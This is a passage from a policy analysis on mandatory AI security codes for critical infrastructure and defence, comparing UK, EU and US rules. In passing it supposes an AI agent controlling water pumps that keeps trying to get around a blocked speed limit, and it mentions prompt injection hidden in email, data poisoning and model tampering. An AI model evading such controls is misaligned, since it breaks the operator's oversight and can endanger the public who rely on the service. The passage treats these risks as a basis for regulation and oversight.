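Real figures fit the model only loosely. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0. Even at the 95th percentile the cost was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. Most companies have little experience of an expensive breach, and the survey has almost no data on costs to anyone else. By contrast, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, and Constantin writes that the NCSC thought the attack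 had contributed to UK growth of only 0.1% that quarter. So the harm spread well beyond the company. But £196 million is already a powerful reason to invest in security, and a carmaker that still fell short may simply have misjudged the risk. Information might correct that misjudgement, but it would do nothing about losses that fall on other people.

After the Medicare incident, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. This is an official judgement, not a measurement, but the same pressure probably applies to security.

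#### Could insurance, liability or purchasing do the job?

People who accept that companies underinvest can still doubt that a compulsory code is the remedy. Insurers can charge careless companies more, and large customers can refuse to deal with them. In Britain, 47% of businesses already have some insurance against cyber risks.

Insurance has a limited effect because an insurer considers only what it may have to pay. In the example, that is the company's own £10 million loss, so the insurer has no more reason than the company to want £1.31 million spent. However, an insurer may well know more about security than its customer, which would help with misjudgement.

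Changing who is liable would address the problem more directly. If the water company had to pay for the whole £100 million loss, it would choose to spend £1.31 million on security even without a code of practice. But a company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than £30 million would treat that as its maximum loss and spend only about £675,000. Victims would also have to prove that the attack and the company's poor security had caused their losses. With a system that learns from data, even the company's own staff may struggle to establish that.

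Purchasing requirements have a longer record. Since 2014, the UK government has required Cyber Essentials, a certificate covering five basic technical controls, in some of its contracts. According to DSIT, only 5% of businesses held it by late 2025, though the share among large businesses had risen from 21% to 35% in a year. Contracts may therefore reach big suppliers reasonably well, but they put little pressure on a water company whose customers are households that cannot switch supplier.

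### Premise 3: too few companies follow voluntary codes

The newest British figures, from a survey Ipsos carried out for DSIT between August and December 2025, are discouraging. The survey found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any practices for managing the risks. This does not establish a decline from the 2024 survey by IFF Research, in which about 40% had security practices specific to AI, because the two surveys used different questions and samples.

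International surveys are more encouraging, though most of their respondents are specialists. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026 and found that 26% of organisations followed no AI framework. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives and experts from 92 countries. According to AB magazine, nearly twice as many as a year earlier had a process for checking the security of AI tools.

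Answers like these may be too generous. The SANS Institute, a security training company, asked leaders and practitioners similar questions. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations, but some of these programmes probably exist mainly on paper.

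The best evidence on the AI Code itself comes from companies that sell AI security. In a survey of 50 of them for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), 92% had heard of the Code and half referred to it when creating or selling their services. That is quick progress for a code then about a year old, but awareness among companies that sell security is a poor guide to awareness at a water company. When asked what would encourage them to offer more, 70% said greater client demand and 51% said legislation, though they would profit from either.

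Appeals from ministers have achieved little. The UK government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026, and ministers wrote personally to every company in the FTSE 350, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Fewer than 15 had signed at launch, according to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*.

The Medicare case is one example of how a developer acts when it can choose its own timetable for reporting. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, using an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff found the message the next afternoon. PM&C judged the timing and method inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. Under the AI Code, developers should similarly warn operators about threats they cannot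 resolve. A water company that waited a month for such a warning would be exposed to the threat in the meantime.

Counting signatures and certificates can understate voluntary adoption. Few businesses hold Cyber Essentials certificates, but 24% told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas the scheme covers. Companies may likewise be following much of the AI Code without declaring it, perhaps without having read it. The code is also new, and the rise in certification among large businesses shows that companies can change their habits quickly.

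I would not be surprised if adoption in infrastructure were a good deal higher than in business generally.

 

Utilities have larger security teams than most companies, and regulators already question them. The share of water, power and defence suppliers that follow the Code would settle the matter, but that figure isn't available from general business surveys. A regulator could get it by asking the companies it supervises, and should do so before ministers legislate.

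### Premise 4: compulsion improves security

To justify a mandatory code, someone would have to show that companies obey it, that it makes them do things they would not have done anyway, and that those things make attacks fail or do less damage. The benefit would also have to outweigh the drawbacks, including the loss of any useful security work that staff drop to comply.

The British law on household devices only partly supports the case for compulsion. It probably led some manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws, but nobody has shown that attacks on the devices became rarer. Compulsory rules for power grids and defence suppliers provide more evidence, though their drafters had ordinary computer systems in mind.

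Comparing the number of attacks before and after a law would be a misleading test of whether it worked. DSIT's survey found that the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year. In the information and communication sector, the share that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22%. If a compulsory code had come into force at the start of that year, ministers would surely have credited it with both falls. A law that requires companies to report incidents could also look like a failure, because it will increase the number on record even if security improves.

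A better test would be to have independent testers attack similar systems at companies just inside and just outside a rule's scope. The £50 million turnover threshold in the British telecoms code is the right kind of boundary for this, but there may be too few companies near it to give a clear answer.

The water company example suggests that even a rather wasteful compulsory code can be worth having when other people bear nine-tenths of the loss. Suppose the code makes the company spend the extra £967,000, but much of the money goes on paperwork. Society still breaks even if about £123,000 of it, roughly an eighth, is as useful as the company's own spending would have been.

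That result assumes the company finds new money. If it keeps to its £347,000 budget and moves half to paperwork, the risk of a breach rises from 4.5% to 7.3%, and society is worse off than with no code. Whether compulsion helps may therefore depend less on how many provisions a code has than on whether companies can pay for them without cutting more effective security measures. For a water company, that depends partly on whether the regulator lets it recover the cost through bills.

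#### Is the science too young?

Opponents can also argue that nobody knows enough about securing AI to write rules for it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, participants in a workshop on the UK Code concluded that risk assessments even a year old might be out of date, and that many organisations lacked the technical capacity to assess AI risks. A rule that lags behind the attacks could force companies to keep using defences that no longer work.

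This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a company to defeat a particular attack or use a particular defence. It is much weaker against duties to restrict permissions, keep logs or know where training data came from. Those measures would still be useful against a new kind of prompt injection, because they limit what a compromised model can do or help staff work out what happened.

### Existing law, delayed models and competitiveness

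Some opponents would say that the law already covers AI. In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to manage risks to the systems those services depend on, and a pump scheduler is one of them. A separate AI law could subject the water company to two sets of rules about the same pumps.

That is a good argument against a new duty but a weaker one against a code. An engineer cannot tell from a general duty to manage risk whether giving a language model access to every pump is acceptable. A code attached to the existing duty, as in telecoms, could specify this.

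The objection about delay is supported by better data. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It reported that, relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation.

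Such delays could even harm security. Narayan (2026), then the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software. If strict security rules kept the best models out of Britain, defenders would lose a tool that attackers elsewhere could still use. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes this case against a clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, citing the GovAI figures.

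The figures do not support it well. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, particularly on training with personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act or any other regulation had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable, so it is too early to conclude that they do not cause delays. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market, and GovAI suggested that American national security concerns might now be the greater obstacle.

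Delays became less common over time, and GovAI suggests this may be because regulators had made clearer how data protection law applied to language models. If so, both uncertainty and strictness deter developers, and a vague compulsory code might delay more models than a demanding but precise one. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of delay into account, which is a milder position than opposing regulation.

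There is less evidence on competitiveness. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". She gave no estimate of the cost, and the government's 2024 consultation had not produced a usable one either. Baker did not reject compulsion altogether, saying that the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident.

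Her warning applies more to developers than to operators. A British firm that sells pump schedulers abroad may lose orders to a foreign rival with lower costs. The water company has no foreign rival for its customers, so they or its shareholders would pay for a code, but the company would not become less competitive.

### Ministers who prefer to wait

The US government opposes strong rules on AI more generally. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The federal government has also opposed attempts by American states to regulate the most advanced models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

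This matters in Britain because, as Smith points out, the country depends on American and Chinese models. The US government would have little reason to object if Britain told a water company to restrict what its model could do, but it might well object if British officials demanded to inspect the American company that built the model. A government that wanted to avoid that dispute could start with operators, but this would leave out the developers, who know most about the model's weaknesses.

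Britain's own policy combines voluntary and compulsory measures. The Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), published on 9 December, covers cyber security across the whole economy and puts voluntary measures first. In it, the government asks larger companies to make cyber risk a matter for the board, require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers and buy insurance. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) also announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and infrastructure providers, and compulsory reporting of ransomware by medium and large businesses. Martin, who saw a version of the plan, reported that the payment ban would cover only "select" infrastructure organisations.

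Ministers say in the plan that they "will not hesitate to intervene further" if the country's resilience falls short. They made a similar threat in 2025 about the code on how boards govern cyber risk, and later that year only 16% of businesses had heard of that code. A threat works better when companies know what would trigger it, and Martin notes that the plan does not specify how the government will decide. For AI in infrastructure, ministers could set a date by which a stated share of operators must be following the Code. They would then also have to find out how many operators follow it now.

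## Codes for AI in critical infrastructure

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 do not mention AI, but they already require a large water company to secure its pump scheduler. They apply to the company that runs the service, not to the firm that built its AI model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the regulations, but ministers and their critics disagree about how far it would cover the model's developer, especially one based abroad.

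### The duty operators already have

The NIS Regulations cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. Thresholds leave out smaller operators. For example, a water company is covered only if it supplies at least 200,000 people.

An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the systems on which its essential service relies. It must also tell its regulator within 72 hours about any incident that significantly affects the continuity of the service. The maximum fine is £17 million. A water company's chatbot that answers questions about bills probably falls outside the duty because the water supply does not depend on it, unless the chatbot gives an attacker a way into the control systems.

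The duty to report incidents applies whether or not an attacker was involved. If an AI agent shuts down pumps because it misunderstood an instruction, the company may have to report the incident just as if an attacker had caused the shutdown with an instruction hidden in an email.

Regulators judge operators largely against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes that the NCSC maintains. The NCSC expanded the framework's coverage of AI risks in 2025, so an inspector can already ask a water company why its language model has access to every pump. But the framework describes good outcomes for computer systems in general, and the inspector has no legally recognised list of AI measures to compare with the company's answer.

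Ministers have not always cited this law when asked about AI. In February 2026 a peer asked how well cyber security legislation dealt with AI threats. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules, which would give the water company little guidance on securing its pumps.

### What official reviews found

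The government has reviewed the NIS Regulations twice, in 2020 and 2022, relying heavily on surveys of the organisations they cover. The 2022 review found that just over half of operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018. The government concluded that the rules were having a good effect, but too slowly.

This is weak evidence that the law improved security, because the review had no comparison group of similar companies outside the law. If, hypothetically, 55 of 100 operators strengthened their policies but 40 would have done so anyway because attacks were becoming more common, the law would have caused only 15 of the changes. The operators also knew that the government was asking, which may have affected their answers, and an operator can strengthen a written policy without changing its security in practice. On the other hand, some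 operators that reported no change may already have had good security.

Surveys of compliance costs have a similar problem. A company that replaces an old control system can attribute the whole cost to regulation, or none of it, depending on how it interprets the question. The answers are a useful rough guide to what companies believe compliance costs them, but they don't show how much companies would have saved without the law.

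Independent inspection can reveal weaknesses that self-assessment misses. In 2023–24, independent assessors examined 58 critical government IT systems against the NCSC's framework. Departments had previously assessed themselves. The National Audit Office reported that the assessors found significant gaps, including in basic controls. These systems belonged to government departments rather than utilities, so the result is not direct evidence about water companies. It is still a good reason to want several years of inspectors' scores before crediting the NIS Regulations with much improvement.

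Incident reports are not much help either. The news site The Record reported in November 2025 that the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which oversees water companies in England and Wales, had received 15 reports in almost two years. Only five concerned cyber security, and those affected systems outside the scope of the law, so the companies had reported them voluntarily. The low count could mean that few attacks succeeded, or that the reporting threshold was too high to capture them.

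Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Second sitting)* reports that an MP examining the Bill told regulators that some in industry were worried about low levels of both reporting and enforcement. Weak enforcement matters because a fine influences companies less when they think it is unlikely. In the earlier invented example, a water company that stood to lose £10 million from an attack would spend about £347,000 on security. If it were certain to pay a £17 million fine as well, it would spend about £635,000. If it thought it had only a one in ten chance of being fined, it would spend about £384,000, only £37,000 more than with no fine. A fine that careful companies could avoid would have a stronger effect, but only if regulators inspected closely enough to tell which companies had been careful.

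### What the Bill changes

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the Commons completed the Bill's third reading on 16 June 2026 and that the Lords began work on it the next day. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. At the end of November, the Bill was close to becoming law, but the two Houses had not agreed on a final text. Much of it will also need secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make later.

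The table compares the existing rules with the main changes. The penalties and the power to issue a code are those in the Bill as introduced.

| | NIS Regulations 2018 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Also large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, medium and large managed service providers, and designated critical suppliers |
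| What they must report | Incidents with a significant effect on the service | Also significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediately disrupting the service |
| Deadline | 72 hours | First notice within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
| Maximum fine for serious breaches | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Code of practice | Operators must have regard to regulators' guidance | A minister can issue a code that courts and regulators must take into account |

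The new maximum fine is higher only for companies with a worldwide turnover above £425 million, the point at which 4% of turnover exceeds £17 million. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

Managed service providers run other organisations' IT, often with deep access to their systems. If a water company outsourced its IT support, the provider would now have duties as well. Providers must have regard to the state of the art in security, and a minister told MPs that this includes considering AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Fourth sitting)*. But the minister's explanation concerned the tools that attackers might use, so a provider could guard carefully against AI-written malware and still give its own AI support agent far too much access.

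#### Designated critical suppliers

The critical supplier category matters most for AI developers. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if it supplies goods or services directly to an operator and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator must believe that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A designated supplier has its own security duties. The UK government describes the power as a response to weaknesses in supply chains, and has promised regulations to clarify what operators must do about their suppliers.

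Selling software to a utility is therefore not enough to bring a company into the regime. Lord Birt proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would have treated companies that create, distribute or support software as regulated digital service providers. It would have covered the maker of the pump scheduler without requiring a regulator to show that the scheduler's failure could stop the water, but it would also have covered many firms whose products could never do so.

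#### Reporting and the code

The change to reporting could be useful for AI. An attacker might use a hidden instruction to make the water company's model order every pump to stop, and a control-room operator might refuse the order. Because the water would keep flowing, the company would probably not have to report this under the 2018 rules. It might have to under the Bill, because the attacker had compromised the system. Ministers widened the reporting test further in September 2026 by adding to the data that companies must consider, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

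In February, an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, had tried to make such reports more informative. His amendment, set out in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have required companies to state whether an incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. The question is sensible, but a company could struggle to answer it within 72 hours, and no company knows of every failure its competitors have had.

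The power to issue a code is the quickest way to give AI security measures some legal force in infrastructure, because Parliament would not need to pass a separate AI Act. The minister could issue a version of the AI Code under the operators' existing duty, and it would have much the same effect as the telecoms code. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, describes the Bill as less prescriptive than NIS2, the EU's equivalent law, so companies will need the extra detail from elsewhere.

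### The clause on AI agents

The government added AI to the Bill late, after the Bill had been before Parliament for more than eleven months. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the regime could deal better with AI cyber risks and with loss of control, in which an autonomous system escapes human oversight. Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it a week later.

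Narayan said ministers wanted, for example, companies to identify and report near misses, organisations to reduce AI risks that affect several of them at once, and investigators to establish the causes of an incident so that others could learn from it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The clause leaves its main definitions, including what counts as losing oversight or control of an agent, to that legislation.

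Those definitions will decide how much work the clause creates. Suppose the water company's agent may adjust pump speeds by up to 10% without approval, and the software blocks its request for a 30% change. If every blocked request counts as a near miss, the company could have hundreds to report each month, and its regulator would soon stop reading them. If only requests that get past the block count, the regulator would never learn about an agent that keeps trying to exceed its limit. A better rule might require a report when the agent tries to get around a control that has blocked it.

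The clause also covers more than AI security, since an agent can escape control without being attacked. A single reporting duty for both cases makes sense because the company has to contain the agent before it knows the cause. Preventive measures differ more between the two cases. Limiting permissions helps in both, while checking incoming emails for hidden instructions only helps against an attack.

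According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith also complained, fairly, that Parliament had so little time to consider it. The Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers had reported on the Bill in July, three months before the clause appeared. The government's impact assessments, published in November 2025 and May 2026, also came before the clause and so could not include its cost. Because so much depends on later regulations, the promised consultation will have to provide much of the scrutiny that Parliament normally would.

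### A power company and three kinds of model

Ministers present the clause as a way to protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) refers to hospitals and utilities, and promises to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". This suggests that operators will carry most of the new duties. In the same press release, Narayan makes a non-binding appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

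Under Smith's much broader reading of the power, an energy company's use of a model could bring both the model and its developer within the Bill as a critical supplier, even if the developer is abroad and the model is open-weight (anyone can download and run it). Neither reading fits every case, as a power company's choices show.

#### A general-purpose model over the internet

If the power company uses a developer's model through an API, the developer supplies a continuing service and runs the computers it depends on. An attacker who broke into those computers could change what the model does for every customer. If the power company uses the model only to draft letters, no regulator could reasonably call the developer critical. But if the model helps decide which generators to run, and the company cannot quickly return to manual control, there is a strong case for designating the developer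 as critical. In that case, Smith is probably right about the reach of the law.

The company might instead buy access to the model from a cloud provider. The cloud provider would then be the direct supplier, and it may already be subject to the NIS Regulations. A test that requires direct supply might miss the developer, even though the cloud provider could know very little about how the developer trained the model. Regulations that did not address this arrangement would give developers an easy way to avoid designation.

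#### A downloaded open-weight model

A power company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers no longer depends on the developer's computers, so a later attack on the developer cannot alter the company's copy. The two may have no contract, and the developer may not know that the company exists. Unless the developer also sells the company updates or support, a regulator would probably struggle to show that the developer relies on its own systems to supply the company.

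Smith's claim is weaker in this case, at least under the designation test in the original Bill. The new clause might change that, depending on how the regulations define their terms. But a duty on the developer would achieve little if the developer had published the weights and could not withdraw them. The power company can still test the model, limit what the model controls and replace it. If the company has adapted the model, it is also the developer under the voluntary AI Code.

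The danger is that someone may have tampered with the model before its release. An operator may not be able to detect this, and its legal duty does not improve its ability to do so. But it can at least avoid using a model whose origin it cannot verify in any task that could cut off the power.

#### A developer abroad

Travers Smith notes that the Bill covers the newly regulated kinds of company wherever they are established, if they provide relevant services in the UK. In practice, a British regulator could fine an American developer with offices in London and expect to be paid, but it would have much more trouble inspecting a Chinese laboratory that had no British staff and had published its model for free.

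Foreign developers are easier to influence through their customers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the government had raised a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. A British regulator can enforce such a ban against a power company without sending anyone overseas. Howse also reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

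These proposals make it less likely that the government is interested only in how operators use AI. Even if current ministers intend to use the agent clause narrowly, later ministers will have whatever power the final text gives them. The regulations could settle much of the dispute by limiting developers' duties to models that can directly change how an essential service runs, and by excluding developers that only publish weights.

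### The EU starts with the builder

In the EU, NIS2 puts security duties on operators, much as the British rules do. The AI Act instead puts most of its duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements address AI security more directly than anything in the NIS Regulations. The security required depends on the circumstances and the risks, so a successful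 attack does not by itself prove that the provider broke the law.

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the Act covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Its introductory text explains the term more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

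The pump scheduler is hard to classify under these descriptions. Its purpose is to fill reservoirs cheaply, which is not a safety function, but a hospital could run out of water if it failed. A company that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules could describe the scheduler as a tool for saving electricity, while a regulator could point to the consequences of a failure. The British approach avoids this problem because its test is simply whether the essential service relies on the system.

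The Act deals more clearly with general-purpose models. If a power company takes a general-purpose model that was not sold for high-risk use and makes it a safety component of the grid, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original developer must still give certain technical information to companies that build on its model, though developers of open-weight models can be exempt. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also protect the models and the infrastructure that runs them. Foreign developers have these duties if they place their models on the EU market.

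The Annex III requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. It will therefore be some time before anyone can measure whether Article 15 changes what companies do.

### The United States regulates the grid and leaves water mostly alone

American power companies have had compulsory cyber security standards for much longer. After a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over the reliability of the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, drafts the standards and puts them to a vote of industry representatives. FERC can then approve a standard, which makes it binding, or send it back. It can also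 order NERC to address a particular subject.

FERC approved the first full set of Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in 2008. They require electricity companies to identify important computer systems, control access to them, manage changes, train staff and plan for recovery, among other things. Auditors check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The US therefore already imposes some of the strictest security rules on a sector that is starting to use AI, although the US president opposes robust regulation of AI.

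The CIP standards have no separate rules for AI and cover an AI system if it meets the same tests as other equipment. The most important test is whether the loss, failure or misuse of a device would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it was needed. A model that opens and closes circuit breakers would clearly meet this test, but one that forecasts the next day's demand might not, even if poisoned data caused it to leave the grid short of power the following evening. NERC chose the 15-minute limit to focus on real-time control, before anyone had to consider AI models that could cause harm more slowly.

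The CIP standards also do not bind power companies' suppliers, over whom FERC has no authority under this law. One of the standards, CIP-013, requires power companies to plan for risks from their suppliers, including how a supplier will tell them about incidents and known vulnerabilities. But it does not cover the actual terms of contracts or whether suppliers keep to them. A power company can therefore comply by asking an AI developer for prompt warnings, even if the developer refuses to promise them.

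Water companies have no equivalent of CIP. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court. The pump scheduler would face much lighter rules in the US than a similar system on the grid, even though people can go longer without electricity than without water.

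Federal advice fills part of the gap. In December 2025 American agencies and their partners abroad, including the NCSC, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. They advised operators to decide whether they needed AI at all, keep humans responsible for decisions and make sure systems could fail safely. They also warned against relying on language models for safety decisions. An operator could follow this advice by sending data from the control system to a model without giving the model access to that system. Later guidance on AI agents, covered in Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), recommended starting with low-risk tasks. All of this guidance is voluntary, but it is probably more useful to an engineer than either Article 15 or the CIP standards in their present form.

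### Dividing the duties between operator and developer

The UK and the US place most of the legal responsibility on the operator, while the EU places more on the developer. Operators and developers can each take measures that the other cannot.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model can control | Operator | It knows which pumps or breakers could endanger people |
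| Keep a manual way to run the service | Operator | It has the staff and the equipment |
| Check training data and test the model before release | Developer | It has the data and knows how it trained the model |
| Test the complete system in its setting | Operator, using the developer's results | The model may behave differently when connected to real controls |
| Warn about a weakness found after release | Developer | It hears from many customers |
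| Record what the model did | Operator, and the developer if it hosts the model | Each may hold only part of the record |

An operator's duty can reach the developer indirectly if the operator insists on these tasks in a contract. Singapore's binding code also begins with the owner of the infrastructure. Relying on contracts works reasonably well when a utility buys from a small software firm that needs its business. It works badly when the supplier is one of the largest AI companies, which may offer the same terms to everyone and lose little if one water company goes elsewhere. Such a supplier could refuse to share test results even if twenty utilities each asked for them.

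Designating the developer would solve that problem better than a stricter duty on utilities. A regulator could examine the developer once on behalf of all utilities and require it to report serious weaknesses to every affected operator. The Bill would already require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres to identify customers likely to have been harmed by an incident and keep them informed, Business Quarter reports.

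Some developers will object that they cannot control what a utility does with a general-purpose model. According to a July 2026 techUK article, responsibility was already moving from customers to technology companies, including "firms that were never structured to hold it". The objection is reasonable if a developer did not know its model was running pumps, but much less persuasive if it sold a water company an agent for that purpose.

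A workable British rule would therefore make the operator responsible for every AI system that its essential service relies on. The developer would have duties only if it hosts or maintains a model that can disrupt the service. The operator should have to tell the developer about such use, so that the developer can accept the duties or refuse the work. If the operator downloaded the model, there may be nobody to tell, and the operator should let the model control only equipment that staff can run safely without it.

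## Codes for AI in defence

A defence ministry buys the AI systems its forces use, so it can require security measures in the contract and reject any bidder that refuses them. A water regulator lacks this leverage over the companies it supervises. Governments therefore impose security requirements on defence suppliers mainly through contracts, and only to a small extent through general AI law.

A defence ministry has several reasons to set AI security terms by contract. A firm of 40 people that sells a model for predicting when helicopter gearboxes need replacing may have the air force as its only customer, so it cannot easily reject the terms and sell to someone else. The air force also suffers directly if an attacker corrupts the maintenance records and the model passes worn gearboxes as safe. Households, by contrast, suffer when a water company's scheduler fails but cannot set terms for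 the company. Contracts also make it easier to keep the model's weaknesses secret. A public regulator could hardly publish its reasons for fining the firm, because an enemy would learn how the model fails, but the ministry's own cleared staff can inspect the model and keep the findings to themselves.

The EU's AI Act leaves this field to national governments. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies supply or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever the supplier is and however dangerous a failure would be. Plenty of military AI also has civilian buyers, which takes it outside the exclusion. If the firm sold its gearbox model to air ambulance services as well as the air force, the Act would apply to the model, but the security requirements in Article 15 would apply only if it counted as high-risk.

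A customer can drop the security conditions in its contracts much faster than a parliament can repeal a law. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended a large part of its conditions in July 2026. Less than seven months earlier, Congress had told it to build AI rules on top of those conditions.

### Section 1513

The U.S. Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI that the department buys, and then to make contractors follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring called this "an important first" in *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

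The section covers any AI system the department acquires, along with its source code, model weights, training data, methods and the software used to evaluate it. It applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such a system. The gearbox firm would have to comply, as would a cloud company that stored the model under a contract with the department. If the firm had built its product on a free open-weight model, the model's original developer would have no duty to comply because it would have no contract with the department. The duties placed on operators of critical infrastructure leave the same gap.

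Congress named several threats:

- insiders, meaning the department's own workforce
- counterfeit parts and data poisoning in the supply chain
- adversarial tampering with AI systems
- unintended exposure or theft of systems or data

Evasion and prompt injection are not on the list. "Adversarial tampering" could cover both, but an attacker can feed the gearbox model misleading vibration readings without changing the model, and a contractor might argue that this is not tampering. The department could remove the ambiguity by naming both attacks in the framework, which must also cover training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

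The requirements must become stricter as the risk rises. The department must prioritize the most capable systems, and the strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. But Congress also told the department to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development and to fit the rules to each contractor's task, so a company that only stores model weights, for example, should not have to check training data.

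To bind contractors, the department must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which supplies standard clauses for defence contracts, or take similar action. In the Act, Congress also asked for the framework to extend existing schemes "to the maximum extent feasible". These include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect government information. Crowell & Moring read the Act as an order to put the AI rules into CMMC, which is a little stricter than the Act's wording.

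The deadlines are the weakest part of the Act. It sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules. It requires only an update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and lets the department set its own milestones. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers the department's internal policy on AI security and required a report by 31 August. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, Congress wanted this report to identify gaps in current practice and any further powers or money the department needed.

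By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have published the framework or a contract clause based on it, though it may have sent Congress both reports, which need not be public. Congress can revise section 1513 each year. Members of the House introduced the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 13 May, a month before the first update was due, so they began without an official account of progress. Unless the final version of that Act amends section 1513, contractors are still waiting for the rules that Congress ordered in 2025.

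### How CMMC works

For most contractors, CMMC mainly added ways to check that they had carried out security measures their defence contracts already required. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes CMMC's three levels.
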